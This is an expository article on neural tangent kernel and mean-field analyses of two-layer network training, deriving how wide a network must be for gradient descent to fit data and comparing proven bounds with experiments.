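# Mean-field and neural tangent kernel analyses of two-layer network training, and the width each requires

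## Two-layer networks and their two infinite-width limits

A two-layer neural network is one of the simplest machine learning models that can learn a complicated function from examples. It passes an input through a single layer of units called neurons and adds up their outputs. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that lowers the error fastest. The error, as a function of the weights, usually has many valleys and flat stretches where gradient descent could stall, but wide networks seldom stall in practice. Two mathematical theories from around 2018 offer explanations. One is based on a function called the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The other, the mean-field theory, treats the neurons like the particles of a gas and follows their distribution.

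Both theories are exact only for a network with infinitely many neurons. Their implications for a real network depend on how many neurons it needs to be close enough to the infinite case.

### The network and its training

Let the input x have d coordinates, and let m be the number of neurons, or width. Neuron i has an incoming weight vector wᵢ with d coordinates and an outgoing weight aᵢ. It contributes

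φ(x; θᵢ) = aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), with θᵢ = (aᵢ, wᵢ).

The activation σ is a fixed nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), or the S-shaped sigmoid. A network with 10,000 neurons and 100 input coordinates has about a million adjustable weights. That is often far more than it needs to fit the n training examples, in which case researchers call it overparameterised.

Write f(x) for the network's output and yⱼ for the label of example xⱼ. The squared loss on the training set is

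L = ½ Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)².

Gradient descent replaces the weights θ by θ − η∇L at each step, where η is the learning rate. As η shrinks, the steps approach a continuous path called gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L, in which k steps correspond to time kη. Theorists mostly work with the flow because they can apply calculus to it. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) note in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* that the flow approximates gradient descent well once the step size is as small as an inverse power of d.

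### Two ways to add up the neurons

So far nothing fixes the constant in front of the sum over neurons, and the whole difference between the two theories starts there. Fang, Dong and Zhang (2020), in *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, cover both cases with one formula:

f(x) = (α/m) Σᵢ φ(x; θᵢ).

Setting α = √m gives NTK scaling, where the output is the sum over neurons divided by √m. Setting α = 1 gives mean-field scaling, where the output is the average over neurons. The choice of α affects how far the weights move during training, but not which functions the network can represent, since the outgoing weights could absorb the constant.

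Suppose that d is fixed and that the inputs and initial weights are of order one, with independent random signs. If every neuron moves a small distance δ so that all the contributions shift in the same direction, each contribution changes by about δ, their sum by about mδ, and the output by about αδ. Each neuron must therefore move about 1/α for the output to change by one. In a network with m = 10,000, that distance is 0.01 under NTK scaling and 1 under mean-field scaling.

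Gradient descent coordinates the neurons' movements, as assumed here, because every neuron follows the gradient of the same error. If the neurons moved in random directions, most of the changes would cancel, and the required distances would be 1 under NTK scaling and 100 under mean-field scaling. Before training, the neurons' contributions do mostly cancel because their signs are random, so the output is of order one under NTK scaling and only about 0.01 under mean-field scaling.

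When the weights move by only 0.01, the activation is nearly linear over that range, so the network behaves like its linearisation, the first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights. No linear approximation holds when the movement is of order one, which is as large as the weights themselves.

Width alone does not produce this near-linearity. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) uses the term "lazy training" for cases where a model follows its linearisation throughout training, and traces this behaviour to the scaling. Its criterion compares how fast the model's derivatives change with how fast the loss falls. For a two-layer network whose neurons contribute zero on average at the start, the paper bounds the ratio of these rates by roughly 1/√m + 1/α. The bound goes to zero whenever α grows with m, however slowly, so NTK scaling is only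 one of many lazy choices. At α = 1 the bound stays of order one however wide the network gets. The paper also reports that convolutional networks for image recognition performed worse when pushed into the lazy regime, which is a good reason to want a theory of the non-lazy regime.

### Predictions under a fixed kernel

The NTK theory follows the network's predictions and mostly ignores its weights. By the chain rule, gradient flow changes the prediction at any input x at the rate

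df(x)/dt = −Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

and the gradients are with respect to all the weights. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced K under that name. It measures how much a training step that corrects the prediction at x′ also shifts the prediction at x. The equation is exact at every width, but on its own it is not much use, because K depends on the weights and the weights keep changing.

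Under NTK scaling the kernel is an average over neurons:

K(x, x′) = (1/m) Σᵢ ∇φ(x; θᵢ)·∇φ(x′; θᵢ).

With many independent neurons this average settles near a value that no longer depends on the random draw. Each neuron then moves only about 1/√m, so the average hardly changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the infinite-width limit the kernel stays constant over any fixed time interval, for activations with a bounded second derivative. (The ReLU, which has a kink, falls outside their proof.)

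Once the kernel is constant, the training problem is one that a first course in differential equations can solve. Let H be the n × n matrix of infinite-width kernel values between training inputs, and let r be the vector of residuals f(xⱼ) − yⱼ. Then

dr/dt = −H r, so r(t) = e^(−Ht) r(0).

The part of the residual along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ decays like e^(−λt). The smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, sets the slowest rate, so the length of the residual vector is at most e^(−λ₀t) times its initial value. It falls a hundredfold within time 4.6/λ₀. If λ₀ is positive, the training error goes to zero for any labels, including random ones. Jacot and colleagues proved that λ₀ is positive for distinct inputs on the unit sphere when the activation is not a polynomial. They also pointed out that the directions with large eigenvalues converge first, which is a reason to stop training early, before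 the network starts fitting noise.

The end point of training also has a closed form. If the network starts with output zero, its trained prediction at a new input x is h(x)ᵀH⁻¹y, where h(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and the training inputs and y is the vector of labels. This is classical kernel regression. The architecture and random initialisation determine the kernel independently of the labels, so the network learns how to combine its random features without learning new ones.

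### The distribution of neurons

Under mean-field scaling the neurons move too far for linearisation, but the network can instead be described by the distribution ρ of its neurons, because swapping two neurons leaves the output unchanged. The output is the average of φ over this distribution, f(x) = ∫ φ(x; θ) ρ(dθ), and the formula applies whether ρ is smooth or a collection of m points.

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, rewrote the squared loss in these terms. Take the average loss over the data, ½E(f(x) − y)², and expand the square:

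L(ρ) = ½E[y²] + ∫ V(θ) ρ(dθ) + ½ ∬ U(θ, θ′) ρ(dθ) ρ(dθ′),

with V(θ) = −E[y φ(x; θ)] and U(θ, θ′) = E[φ(x; θ) φ(x; θ′)]. The term V is low for neurons whose output correlates with the label, and U is high for pairs of neurons that duplicate each other.

This loss is convex in ρ because the output is linear in ρ and the squared error is convex in the output. It is generally not convex in the weights, as a network with two neurons shows. Suppose the inputs are one-dimensional, the activations are ReLU, the outgoing weights are fixed at 1, and the target is |x|/2. Incoming weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both fit the target perfectly. Halfway between them, both weights are zero, so the network outputs zero everywhere and the loss is positive. A convex function cannot be zero at two points and positive between them. This counterexample does not arise for ρ, because both settings give the same distribution,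 with half its mass at 1 and half at −1. Mixing two distributions means taking some neurons from each, not averaging the neurons' weights.

The equation of motion comes out in a few lines. Differentiating the loss with respect to one neuron's weights gives 1/m times the gradient of

Ψ(θ; ρ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′) ρ(dθ′) = E[φ(x; θ)(f(x) − y)],

which is the correlation between that neuron's output and the current error. Multiply the speed of the flow by m to cancel the 1/m, and each neuron moves according to dθᵢ/dt = −∇Ψ(θᵢ; ρₜ). Now take any smooth function g of a neuron's weights and follow its average over the network. The chain rule gives

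d/dt ∫ g dρₜ = −∫ ∇g·∇Ψ dρₜ,

and integration by parts turns this into an equation for the distribution itself:

∂ₜρₜ = ∇·(ρₜ ∇Ψ(θ; ρₜ)).

This is the mean-field equation. It has the form of the equation for a fluid that conserves mass, except that the velocity at each point depends on where the rest of the fluid is.

The limiting equation does not contain the width m. Chizat and Bach (2018) point out in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* that a finite network obeys the same equation. The only difference is that the finite network starts from m separate points instead of the full initial distribution. Width therefore affects training through the initial sampling error and how the equation changes that error over time.

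### What convexity leaves open

Although the loss is convex in ρ, gradient descent can in general stop at a distribution that does not minimize it, because it cannot change ρ in every way that convexity allows. Neurons move continuously, so if all of them stay within two separate regions for some time, the share in each region stays constant, even when moving mass from one to the other would lower the loss. Mei and colleagues call this local mass conservation.

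Chizat and Bach found conditions that rule this out. Each neuron's output must have a scaling property called homogeneity, such as doubling when the outgoing weight doubles. The initial distribution of neurons must also be spread widely enough. For sigmoid activations, it is enough to start all outgoing weights at zero and have the incoming weights cover the whole space. Under these conditions and some technical regularity assumptions, if the distribution of neurons converges over time, its limit is a global minimum of the loss. As m and t both go to infinity, the loss of the finite network then approaches the same minimum.

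This is a strong theorem for a problem that is not convex in the weights, but Chizat and Bach call it "non-quantitative". If the flow converges, the loss falls within any given tolerance once the width m and time t are large enough, but the theorem gives no convergence rate and no way to calculate the m or t required. Chizat and Bach also could not rule out flows that never converge. Their experiments were much more encouraging. For a ReLU target built from 4 neurons, training failed with 5 neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100.

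To find the required width m, one must measure how far the finite network deviates from its mean-field limit. The neurons start as independent draws from the initial distribution, but training couples them because each one moves in response to an error that all of them produce. If they still stay close to independent draws from the mean-field limit at later times, propagation of chaos holds. The term comes from the physics of gases, where "chaos" means statistical independence.

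Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, pair each neuron of the finite network with an ideal twin that starts in the same place but moves as it would in the infinite network. The difference between their positions, Δᵢ, is zero at the start. The function error is the mean squared difference between the outputs of the finite network and its limit at the same time. With high probability, it is at most a constant times the square of the average |Δᵢ|, plus (log m)/m. The second term is sampling error and is about 0.0009 for m = 10,000. The growth of Δᵢ is harder to control, and the standard argument can only bound it by an exponential in time.

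### Putting both theories on one clock

Theorems in both theories involve training time, but its units differ between the two. Suppose each neuron moves at c times the speed of plain gradient flow. Under the scaling α/m, predictions then change at a rate proportional to cα²/m, so their speed is of order one when c = m/α². Under NTK scaling (α = √m), this gives c = 1, which is plain gradient flow. Under mean-field scaling (α = 1), it gives c = m, the factor used in the derivation above.

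Without that factor, a mean-field network with 10,000 neurons takes 10,000 units of time to do what the mean-field equation describes as happening in one. Only the unit of time changes, not the training itself. Learning rates rescale in the same way. Jacot and colleagues used a learning rate of 1.0 in their experiments and noted that it behaves much like 0.01 in a conventionally parameterised network of width 100.

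When time is rescaled so that predictions change at rate one, neurons move at rate 1/α. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, used this time scale to describe both limits in a single model, where α controls how fast the kernel changes. They bounded the gap between the full mean-field dynamics and its linearised version by a term of order t²/α, times a factor that grows with the number of weights per neuron. For a large fixed α, the kernel description is therefore accurate early in training, and the mean-field description applies on longer time scales. Ignoring constants, the bound stops being informative around t = 10 when α = 100.

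The training loss above is a sum over examples. Many papers use the average instead, which divides every eigenvalue by n and makes every convergence time n times longer. When training uses each example only once, the training time also determines how much data is needed. With steps of size ε, training to time T uses T/ε examples, and mean-field theorems typically require ε to be well below 1/d.

### Three questions about width

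The question "How wide must the network be?" can mean at least three things, and the right answer to one may be useless for the others.

"Wide enough" can mean wide enough for gradient descent to fit the training data, bringing the training loss to zero or below some target. The required width then depends on the number of training examples, n, and on how hard the examples are to tell apart, which λ₀ measures in the NTK theory. Meeting this standard doesn't show that a network can predict labels for new inputs, since a network can meet it by fitting random labels.

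"Wide enough" can mean that the network tracks its infinite-width limit, with the function error below some tolerance at every time up to T. The required width then depends on T, often heavily. Tracking the limit closely doesn't guarantee that training succeeds, because the limit itself can stall.

"Wide enough" can also mean wide enough to reach a given test error, the average squared error on fresh examples from the same source. Users of the network care about this, but it is usually the hardest to prove directly. For the linearised network with inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that the test error is close to that of the infinite-width limit once md is much larger than n, up to logarithmic factors. With n = 50,000 examples and d = 100 input coordinates, this condition requires m to be well over 500 neurons. But the theorem only compares the linearised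 network with its own limit, so if the limit has a large test error, the network does too.

Tracking can be used to bound test error. If the limit has learned the target by time T and the finite network has stayed close to the limit, then the finite network has learned the target too. With noiseless labels, the square root of its test error is at most the sum of the square roots of the limit's test error and the function error between the two, so if both are 0.01, the finite network's test error is at most 0.04. But a finite network can also learn the target without tracking the limit. Ten neurons were enough in Chizat and Bach's ReLU experiment, even though ten random draws approximate a continuous distribution poorly. A width that guarantees tracking may therefore be far larger than the width needed for good predictions.

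## Fitting arbitrary labels in the NTK regime

If the kernel stayed fixed and λ₀ were positive, gradient flow would fit any labels at an exponential rate. A finite-width network's kernel differs slightly from its infinite-width value at initialization and changes as the weights move. If it changes too much, its smallest eigenvalue can fall to zero, and part of the residual can stop shrinking. A proof for finite width therefore has to bound the change in the kernel, and the obvious way is to bound how far the weights move.

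Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, found a width at which this works for ReLU networks. Their network uses NTK scaling. The incoming weights start as independent standard Gaussians, the outgoing weights are +1 or −1 at random, and only the incoming weights train. All inputs have length one, and no label exceeds some constant in size. Suppose that

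m ≥ C n⁶ / (λ₀⁴ δ³)

for a suitable constant C. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the initial weights, the residual vector r(t) satisfies

‖r(t)‖² ≤ e^(−λ₀t) ‖r(0)‖² at every time t ≥ 0.

This is half the rate that a constant kernel would give. The labels can be anything of bounded size, including pure noise.

The required width is enormous because the n⁶ factor alone is 10¹⁸ for n = 1,000 examples. But the proof is short, and each power in the formula can be traced to a specific step.

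### When λ₀ is positive

A ReLU neuron is active on an input x when w·x ≥ 0. The gradient of the output with respect to that neuron's incoming weights is then ±x/√m, and otherwise it is zero. The kernel is therefore

K(x, x′) = (x·x′) × (the fraction of neurons active on both x and x′).

At infinite width, this fraction is (π − θ)/(2π), where θ is the angle between the two inputs. A neuron is active on any single input with probability ½, so every diagonal entry of the limiting matrix H is ½. The average eigenvalue equals the average diagonal entry, so λ₀ is at most ½.

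With two inputs, the eigenvalues of H are ½ ± cos θ (π − θ)/(2π). Both are ½ when the inputs are at right angles. When the angle is 0.1 radians, the smaller one is about 0.018, and it goes to zero as the angle does. This makes sense because if two nearly identical inputs have different labels, the network has to learn a function that changes steeply between them, which takes a long time.

For any number of inputs, Du and colleagues prove that λ₀ is positive as long as no two inputs are parallel. The matrix H can be singular only if some weighted combination of the functions

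gⱼ(w) = xⱼ if w·xⱼ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise,

vanishes for almost every w. Each gⱼ is constant except for a jump across the hyperplane w·xⱼ = 0. If no two inputs are parallel, these hyperplanes are all different, so the i-th one contains a point that lies on none of the others. Crossing the i-th hyperplane at that point makes gᵢ jump by xᵢ while all the other functions stay constant. The combination can remain zero only if gᵢ has coefficient zero, and the same goes for every i.

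The argument is neat but gives no lower bound on λ₀. The required width contains a factor of λ₀⁻⁴, so it can be very large even when λ₀ is positive.

### Allowed movement and actual movement

The proof first compares the kernel matrix at the start of training, K(0), with its limit H. It measures the gap in the operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. A change of size ε in this norm moves each eigenvalue by at most ε.

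Each entry of K(0) is an average of m independent terms between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for such averages, all n² entries are within 4√(log(n/δ)/m) of their limits, the entries of H, with probability at least 1 − δ. The operator norm of K(0) − H is at most n times its largest entry in absolute value. A width of only 256 n² log(n/δ)/λ₀² is therefore enough to keep K(0) within λ₀/4 of H in operator norm, which makes the smallest eigenvalue of K(0) at least ¾λ₀.

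The next step is to work out how far the neurons can move without changing the kernel too much. The kernel depends on the weights only through which neurons are active on which inputs. Suppose that no neuron has moved further than R. A neuron can have switched on or off for an input x only if it started within R of the boundary, so that |w(0)·x| < R. Since w(0)·x is a standard Gaussian, this has probability at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R. A kernel entry involves two inputs, so its expected change is at most about 1.6R.

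Du and colleagues add up these changes over all n² entries and apply Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total change, and therefore its operator norm, is at most about 1.6n²R/δ. This is below λ₀/4 if the radius R is at most about 0.16δλ₀/n². The smallest eigenvalue then stays above λ₀/2 as long as every neuron stays within R of its starting point. The bound holds for all movements within this radius at once, which is necessary because the direction in which training moves a neuron depends on the random initial weights.

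How far do the neurons actually move? Suppose that the smallest eigenvalue has stayed above λ₀/2 so far. The residual then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t/2). Each example pushes a neuron with a force of at most |rⱼ|/√m, so the neuron's speed is at most

(1/√m) Σⱼ |rⱼ| ≤ √(n/m) ‖r(t)‖.

Integrating over time bounds the distance travelled by 2√n ‖r(0)‖/(λ₀√m). (The paper leaves out the factor of 2, because it uses the decay rate of the squared residual for the residual itself. Only a constant changes.) The labels and the initial outputs are both of order one, so ‖r(0)‖² averages about n, and Markov's inequality bounds it by a constant times n/δ. The actual movement is therefore at most of order

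n/(λ₀√(mδ)).

The bound on the neurons' actual movement requires the kernel to stay good, which in turn requires the neurons to stay close. To avoid circular reasoning, suppose some neuron reaches distance R, and consider the first moment this happens. Until then every neuron was within R, so the kernel was good and the bound on actual movement applies up to that moment. If that bound is smaller than R, no neuron can have reached R, which is a contradiction. The neurons therefore stay within R and the kernel stays good for all time.

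The argument requires neurons to move continuously, since a neuron that jumped might skip past R. Under gradient descent with finite steps, neurons do jump, and one can cross a boundary in the middle of a step. To handle this, Du and colleagues separate out the neurons that start within R of a boundary and treat their effect as a small error. With a step size of order λ₀/n², the required width is the same as for gradient flow. It also stays the same, up to a logarithmic factor, when the outgoing weights are trained.

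### Where the sixth power comes from

The proof works when the actual movement is smaller than the allowed movement. Leaving out constants, this means

n/(λ₀√(mδ)) < δλ₀/n², or √m > n³/(λ₀² δ^(3/2)),

and squaring gives m > n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³).

The neurons' movement falls only like 1/√m, so solving for m squares every loose factor in the comparison, which greatly increases the width bound. Two of the three powers of n in √m come from summing the n² kernel entries. The third comes from the movement bound, where summing the gradient contributions of n examples gives a factor of √n and the length of the initial residual gives another. One factor of 1/λ₀ reflects how little the kernel may change, and the other reflects how long the neurons keep moving. The powers of δ all come from Markov's inequality.

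The constants increase the required width further. With 16 inputs, labels ±1, the best possible λ₀ of ½, and δ = 0.01 each time the proof uses Markov's inequality, the steps above give a width of about 6.6 × 10¹⁶ neurons.

The formula for the required width includes neither the training time nor the target error. The neurons slow down exponentially, so they travel a finite distance even if training never stops, and the movement bound covers that entire distance. By the time the bound on the residual has fallen to a tenth of its initial value, the bound on the distance traveled has reached 90% of its limit. Another tenfold reduction takes a further 4.6/λ₀ of training time but adds only another 9% of the limit. A smaller target error therefore requires more training time, in proportion to the logarithm of 1/error, but no more neurons.

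The theorem thus extends beyond the fixed time interval in the result of Jacot and colleagues. Du and colleagues also compare their result with a theorem that Li and Liang proved the same year for a different loss function. The width in that theorem grows with the inverse of the target error, so it does not guarantee zero training loss at any finite width.

### The hidden effect of input dimension

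The input dimension d also does not appear explicitly in the formula, but λ₀ depends on it. In low dimension, many points on a sphere crowd together. A set of n random points has about n²/2 pairs, and the closest pair is typically about n^(−2/(d−1)) apart. The smallest eigenvalue of H, λ₀, cannot exceed the smaller eigenvalue of the 2 × 2 block for this pair, which is roughly proportional to the distance between the two points.

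Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, proved that for random points on the sphere and a ReLU network with both layers trained, the smallest eigenvalue is between about n^(−4/(d−1)) and n^(−2/(d−1)), up to logarithmic factors. Training only the incoming weights, as Du and colleagues do in their main theorem, removes part of the kernel and cannot raise the smallest eigenvalue, so the upper bound still applies.

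For d = 5 the upper bound on λ₀ is n^(−1/2), so the factor λ₀⁻⁴ contributes at least n² and the required width grows at least like n⁸. For d = 3 the width grows at least like n¹⁰. The eigenvalue stays roughly constant only if d grows at least as fast as log n. With n = 50,000 and d = 100, the eigenvalue's dependence on n is a minor concern, since even n^(−4/(d−1)) is about 0.65. The n⁶ theorem is best read as applying to data of reasonably high dimension.

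### How much of the exponent is due to ReLU

Du and colleagues say they used only the simplest probability inequalities and expected better ones to reduce the required width. Song and Yang (2019) confirmed that better inequalities do so in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, using the same network and overall argument.

Song and Yang replace the sum over kernel entries with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squares. If all n² entries of a matrix have size ε, their sum is n²ε, but the operator norm is at most nε. The Frobenius norm avoids this extra factor of n. They also replace Markov's inequality with Bernstein's, which uses the neurons' independence. In a wide network, the fraction of neurons that start near a boundary is almost certain to be close to its expected value, so each kernel entry changes by at most about 3R, except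 with probability exponentially small in mR.

These two changes raise the allowed radius from about δλ₀/n² to about λ₀/n. The weights stay within this radius if n/(λ₀√m) < λ₀/n, up to logarithms, which gives a width of order n⁴/λ₀⁴. The dependence on the failure probability also drops from 1/δ³ to a power of log(1/δ). So two of the six powers of n in the earlier bound did not come from ReLU. Later proofs for squared loss require far fewer neurons than this, and logarithmic width can be enough for classification with a margin.

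Exponents from different papers are not always directly comparable. E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties of Two-layer Neural Network*, prove convergence for ReLU networks that train both layers, with a width of order n²/(λ⁴δ) up to a logarithm. Their λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel matrix divided by n, so it is at most λ₀/n. Substituting λ₀/n for λ turns n² into n⁶, so the result improves on the earlier n⁶ bound in its dependence on δ but not on n.

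### A machine-checked proof with explicit constants

Most theorems of this kind leave the constant unspecified, so they do not give an actual number of neurons. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives one for networks with the tanh activation, a smooth S-shaped function. Zhu wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose software checks every step.

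Both layers train in Zhu's network. The neurons start in pairs with identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, +1 and −1. Each pair cancels, so the initial output is exactly zero and the initial residual is just −y. This trick removes one of the places where Du and colleagues needed Markov's inequality. If λ₀ is positive and the width meets two explicit conditions, then with probability at least 1 − δ

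‖r(t)‖² ≤ e^(−λ₀t/2) ‖y‖² for all t.

The rate is half that of Du and colleagues because Zhu's proof allows for losing half of λ₀ to the initial sampling error and half of the remainder to drift.

Working in Lean, Zhu also had to prove things that informal papers tend to assume, such as the existence and uniqueness of the gradient flow. In the version first submitted for review, Zhu still assumed the bound on each neuron's movement, which is the circular step. The current version derives the bound by the same first-moment argument that Du and colleagues use.

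A smooth activation makes the kernel's drift easier to control. A ReLU neuron's gradient jumps when the neuron crosses a boundary, so the proof has to count how many neurons start near one. The slope of tanh changes gradually, so if every neuron moves by at most B, with B below 1, each kernel entry changes by at most 14B, regardless of the random initialization. The constant 14 comes from the bounds on tanh and its derivatives, for inputs of length at most one. The kernel matrix therefore changes by at most 14nB in operator norm, and Zhu requires this to be less than λ₀/4.

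For labels of size one, the bound on the actual movement is B = 12n/(λ₀√m). Putting the two together gives

14n × 12n/(λ₀√m) < λ₀/4, or m > 672² n⁴/λ₀⁴.

This is the drift condition, and 672² is about 450,000. The power of n is four because the change in the matrix is at most n times the change in one entry, whereas Du and colleagues used a factor of n². Song and Yang reached the same power for ReLU with a better probability bound. With tanh, this step needs no probability bound.

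Zhu evaluated both width conditions at δ = 0.01 for random inputs on a sphere. Each width range runs from the width at the median λ₀ to the width at the smallest λ₀ among ten random draws of the inputs.

| | 16 points, d = 8 | 32 points, d = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated λ₀ over ten draws | 0.048 to 0.066 | 0.054 to 0.086 |
| Width for the initial kernel (concentration) | 1.8 to 2.7 × 10⁸ | 3.9 to 9.0 × 10⁸ |
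| Width for the kernel drift | 2.5 to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.0 to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

A network has to satisfy both conditions, so the stricter one, the drift condition, sets the required width. With 16 points and λ₀ = 0.05, that width is 4.7 × 10¹⁵, the product of a constant of 450,000, an n⁴ of about 66,000 and a λ₀⁻⁴ of 160,000. The power of n is the smallest of these factors, and a better exponent on n alone would not make the guarantee practical at this scale. Even at the lower end of the range, the network would need more than 10¹⁶ weights to fit 16 labels.

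Doubling n at a fixed λ₀ would multiply the width by 16. The lower figure in Zhu's table rises only about fourfold because the 32 points lie in a space of twice the dimension and their median λ₀ is larger.

### Why n⁴ for tanh may not beat n⁶ for ReLU

Zhu's theorem assumes that λ₀ is positive, and the values in the table are numerical estimates that Lean has not verified. The assumption fails, for example, if all incoming weights start at zero and there are more inputs than input dimensions. In that case tanh behaves like a linear function, so the kernel matrix contains only the inner products of the inputs and is singular. For Gaussian initial weights, a later theorem by Du and other coauthors shows that λ₀ is positive for tanh if no two inputs are parallel.

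The smallest eigenvalue λ₀ can still be extremely small. *Effect of Activation Functions on the Training of Overparametrized Neural Nets* (Panigrahi, Shetty and Goyal, 2019) bounds it for the kernel of the incoming weights with tanh activation. If the inputs span only d′ dimensions, with d′ at most of order (log n)^0.75, then λ₀ is at most exp(−c n^(1/(2d′))) for some constant c. The factor λ₀⁻⁴ therefore grows faster than any polynomial in n, including the n⁴ factor.

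A network with a polynomial activation of degree p has a kernel of rank at most order d′^p, so its kernel matrix becomes singular once n exceeds that rank. Polynomials approximate tanh and its slope very well, so a tanh network's kernel matrix becomes nearly singular too. The slope of ReLU is a step, which polynomials approximate badly, and this keeps the small eigenvalues further from zero. For ReLU, Panigrahi and colleagues prove a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue that depends on how well separated the inputs are and shrinks only logarithmically with n.

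Panigrahi and colleagues also compared the activations by training networks with a million neurons on 10 or 50 randomly labeled points, evenly spaced on a circle in a ten-dimensional space. ReLU reached zero training error much faster than tanh. Low dimension may matter less for real images, since they found that a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images spread over far more than log n dimensions.

The smaller exponent for smooth activations holds only for a given λ₀, so whether a tanh network needs fewer neurons than a ReLU network depends on the data.

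### A sharper variance bound

Zhu controls the initial kernel with the matrix version of Bernstein's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of independent random matrices deviates from its mean. Each pair of neurons contributes one matrix. The inequality requires a bound on the variance of these matrices, and the usual shortcut is to square the largest size any of them could have. For tanh and n points, this gives 4n², which is 1,024 for 16 points and 4,096 for 32.

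The shortcut is very pessimistic because it treats every pair of neurons as if it always contributed a matrix of the largest possible size, stretching vectors in the same direction. The operator norm of the average squared matrix is also a valid variance bound, and Zhu's numerical estimates of it have medians of about 20 and 34. Using these estimates, the width needed to get the initial kernel within 0.3 of its mean is 36 to 53 times smaller for 16 points and 94 to 121 times smaller for 32 points, where it falls from 1.7 million neurons to between 14,000 and 18,000.

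The convergence proof needs an accuracy of about λ₀/2, which is much finer than 0.3. At that accuracy, the sharper bound reduces the concentration width for 32 points from roughly 100 or 200 million to between 0.6 and 1.9 million. The inequality is classical and Lean has checked it, but Zhu has not yet built it into the main theorem. Doing so would not change the overall width requirement, because the drift condition already requires more than ten million times the width that concentration does.

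### Why the norm matters

The gap between n² and n in the drift bounds came from the choice of matrix norm. Zhu points out that the choice of norm for the weights also matters when bounding how much the network's output differs from that of its linearisation. Taylor's theorem bounds this error by half the size of the second derivative times the square of the distance the weights move, and both the size and the distance depend on the norm.

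Suppose a network has m = 10,000 neurons and each moves by 0.01. The network then moves by 0.01 in the sup norm, which is the largest movement of any single neuron, and by 1 in the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared movements. According to Zhu's calculation, the second derivative is of order √m = 100 in the sup norm and 1/√m = 0.01 in the Euclidean norm. Ignoring constants, the error bound is the second derivative times the squared distance, which is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01 in the sup norm and 0.01 × 1² = 0.01 in the Euclidean norm. Combining the sup-norm second derivative with the Euclidean distance would give a useless bound of 100.

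A proof in the sup norm can also give the expected error of order 1/√m, as it does in the example, if it uses Zhu's own convergence theorem, which bounds each neuron's movement by a multiple of 1/√m. Zhu's conclusion that such a proof cannot give this order seems too strong, because it relies on a movement bound of order one. A proof must avoid mixing the two norms, because that makes the error bound larger by a factor of m.

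### The widths at which training works

These theorems all give sufficient widths, and none shows that training fails in a narrower network. There are good reasons to think the widths are far larger than necessary. The proofs allow for a worst case in which every example pushes a neuron in the same direction, all the changes in the kernel reinforce each other, and the whole residual decays at the slowest possible rate. A typical training run comes nowhere near meeting all three conditions at once.

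Experiments support the mechanism of the proof much better than the width it requires. Du and colleagues trained networks of several widths on 1,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions, with random labels. Consistent with the proof's mechanism, in wider networks the loss fell faster, fewer neurons switched on or off, and the neuron that moved furthest stayed closer to its starting point. But a width of n⁶ would mean 10¹⁸ neurons, more than any computer could hold, so the networks tested were far narrower than the theorem requires.

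In an experiment by E and colleagues, gradient descent on a network with 10,000 neurons fitted random labels for 50 points at an exponential rate. A width bound that scales as n⁶ would require about 16 billion neurons for 50 points, without including the constant or the dependence on λ₀. The kernel can also stay nearly constant well below the theoretical widths. In the million-neuron networks of Panigrahi and colleagues, its eigenvalues and eigenvectors hardly changed during training.

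Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, report that gradient descent seems to fit any labels once the number of weights exceeds the number of examples by a constant factor. For Zhu's 16 points in eight dimensions, that would be a few neurons, whereas the proof requires more than 10¹⁵.

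## How close NTK widths come to the parameter count

The estimate of a few neurons comes from counting. To fit n labels exactly, the weights must satisfy n equations, one per example. A network with m neurons and d input coordinates has md incoming weights, and n generic equations need at least n unknowns. So md should be at least n, which means a width of at least n/d. (The m outgoing weights add little to the total when d is large.)

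A proof based on the kernel of the incoming weights needs at least as many of these weights, md, as there are examples, n. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of each example's prediction with respect to the incoming weights. The kernel matrix JJᵀ has rank at most md. If md is below n, the matrix has a zero eigenvalue, and the kernel does not guarantee that the whole residual shrinks.

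A nonlinear network can in principle fit n data points with fewer than n weights. Montanari and Zhong (2020) point out in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* that a constant number of neurons with a saw-shaped activation can fit generic data to any fixed accuracy. But such solutions are fragile, and Misiakiewicz and Montanari add that solutions with fewer than n weights are typically hard to compute.

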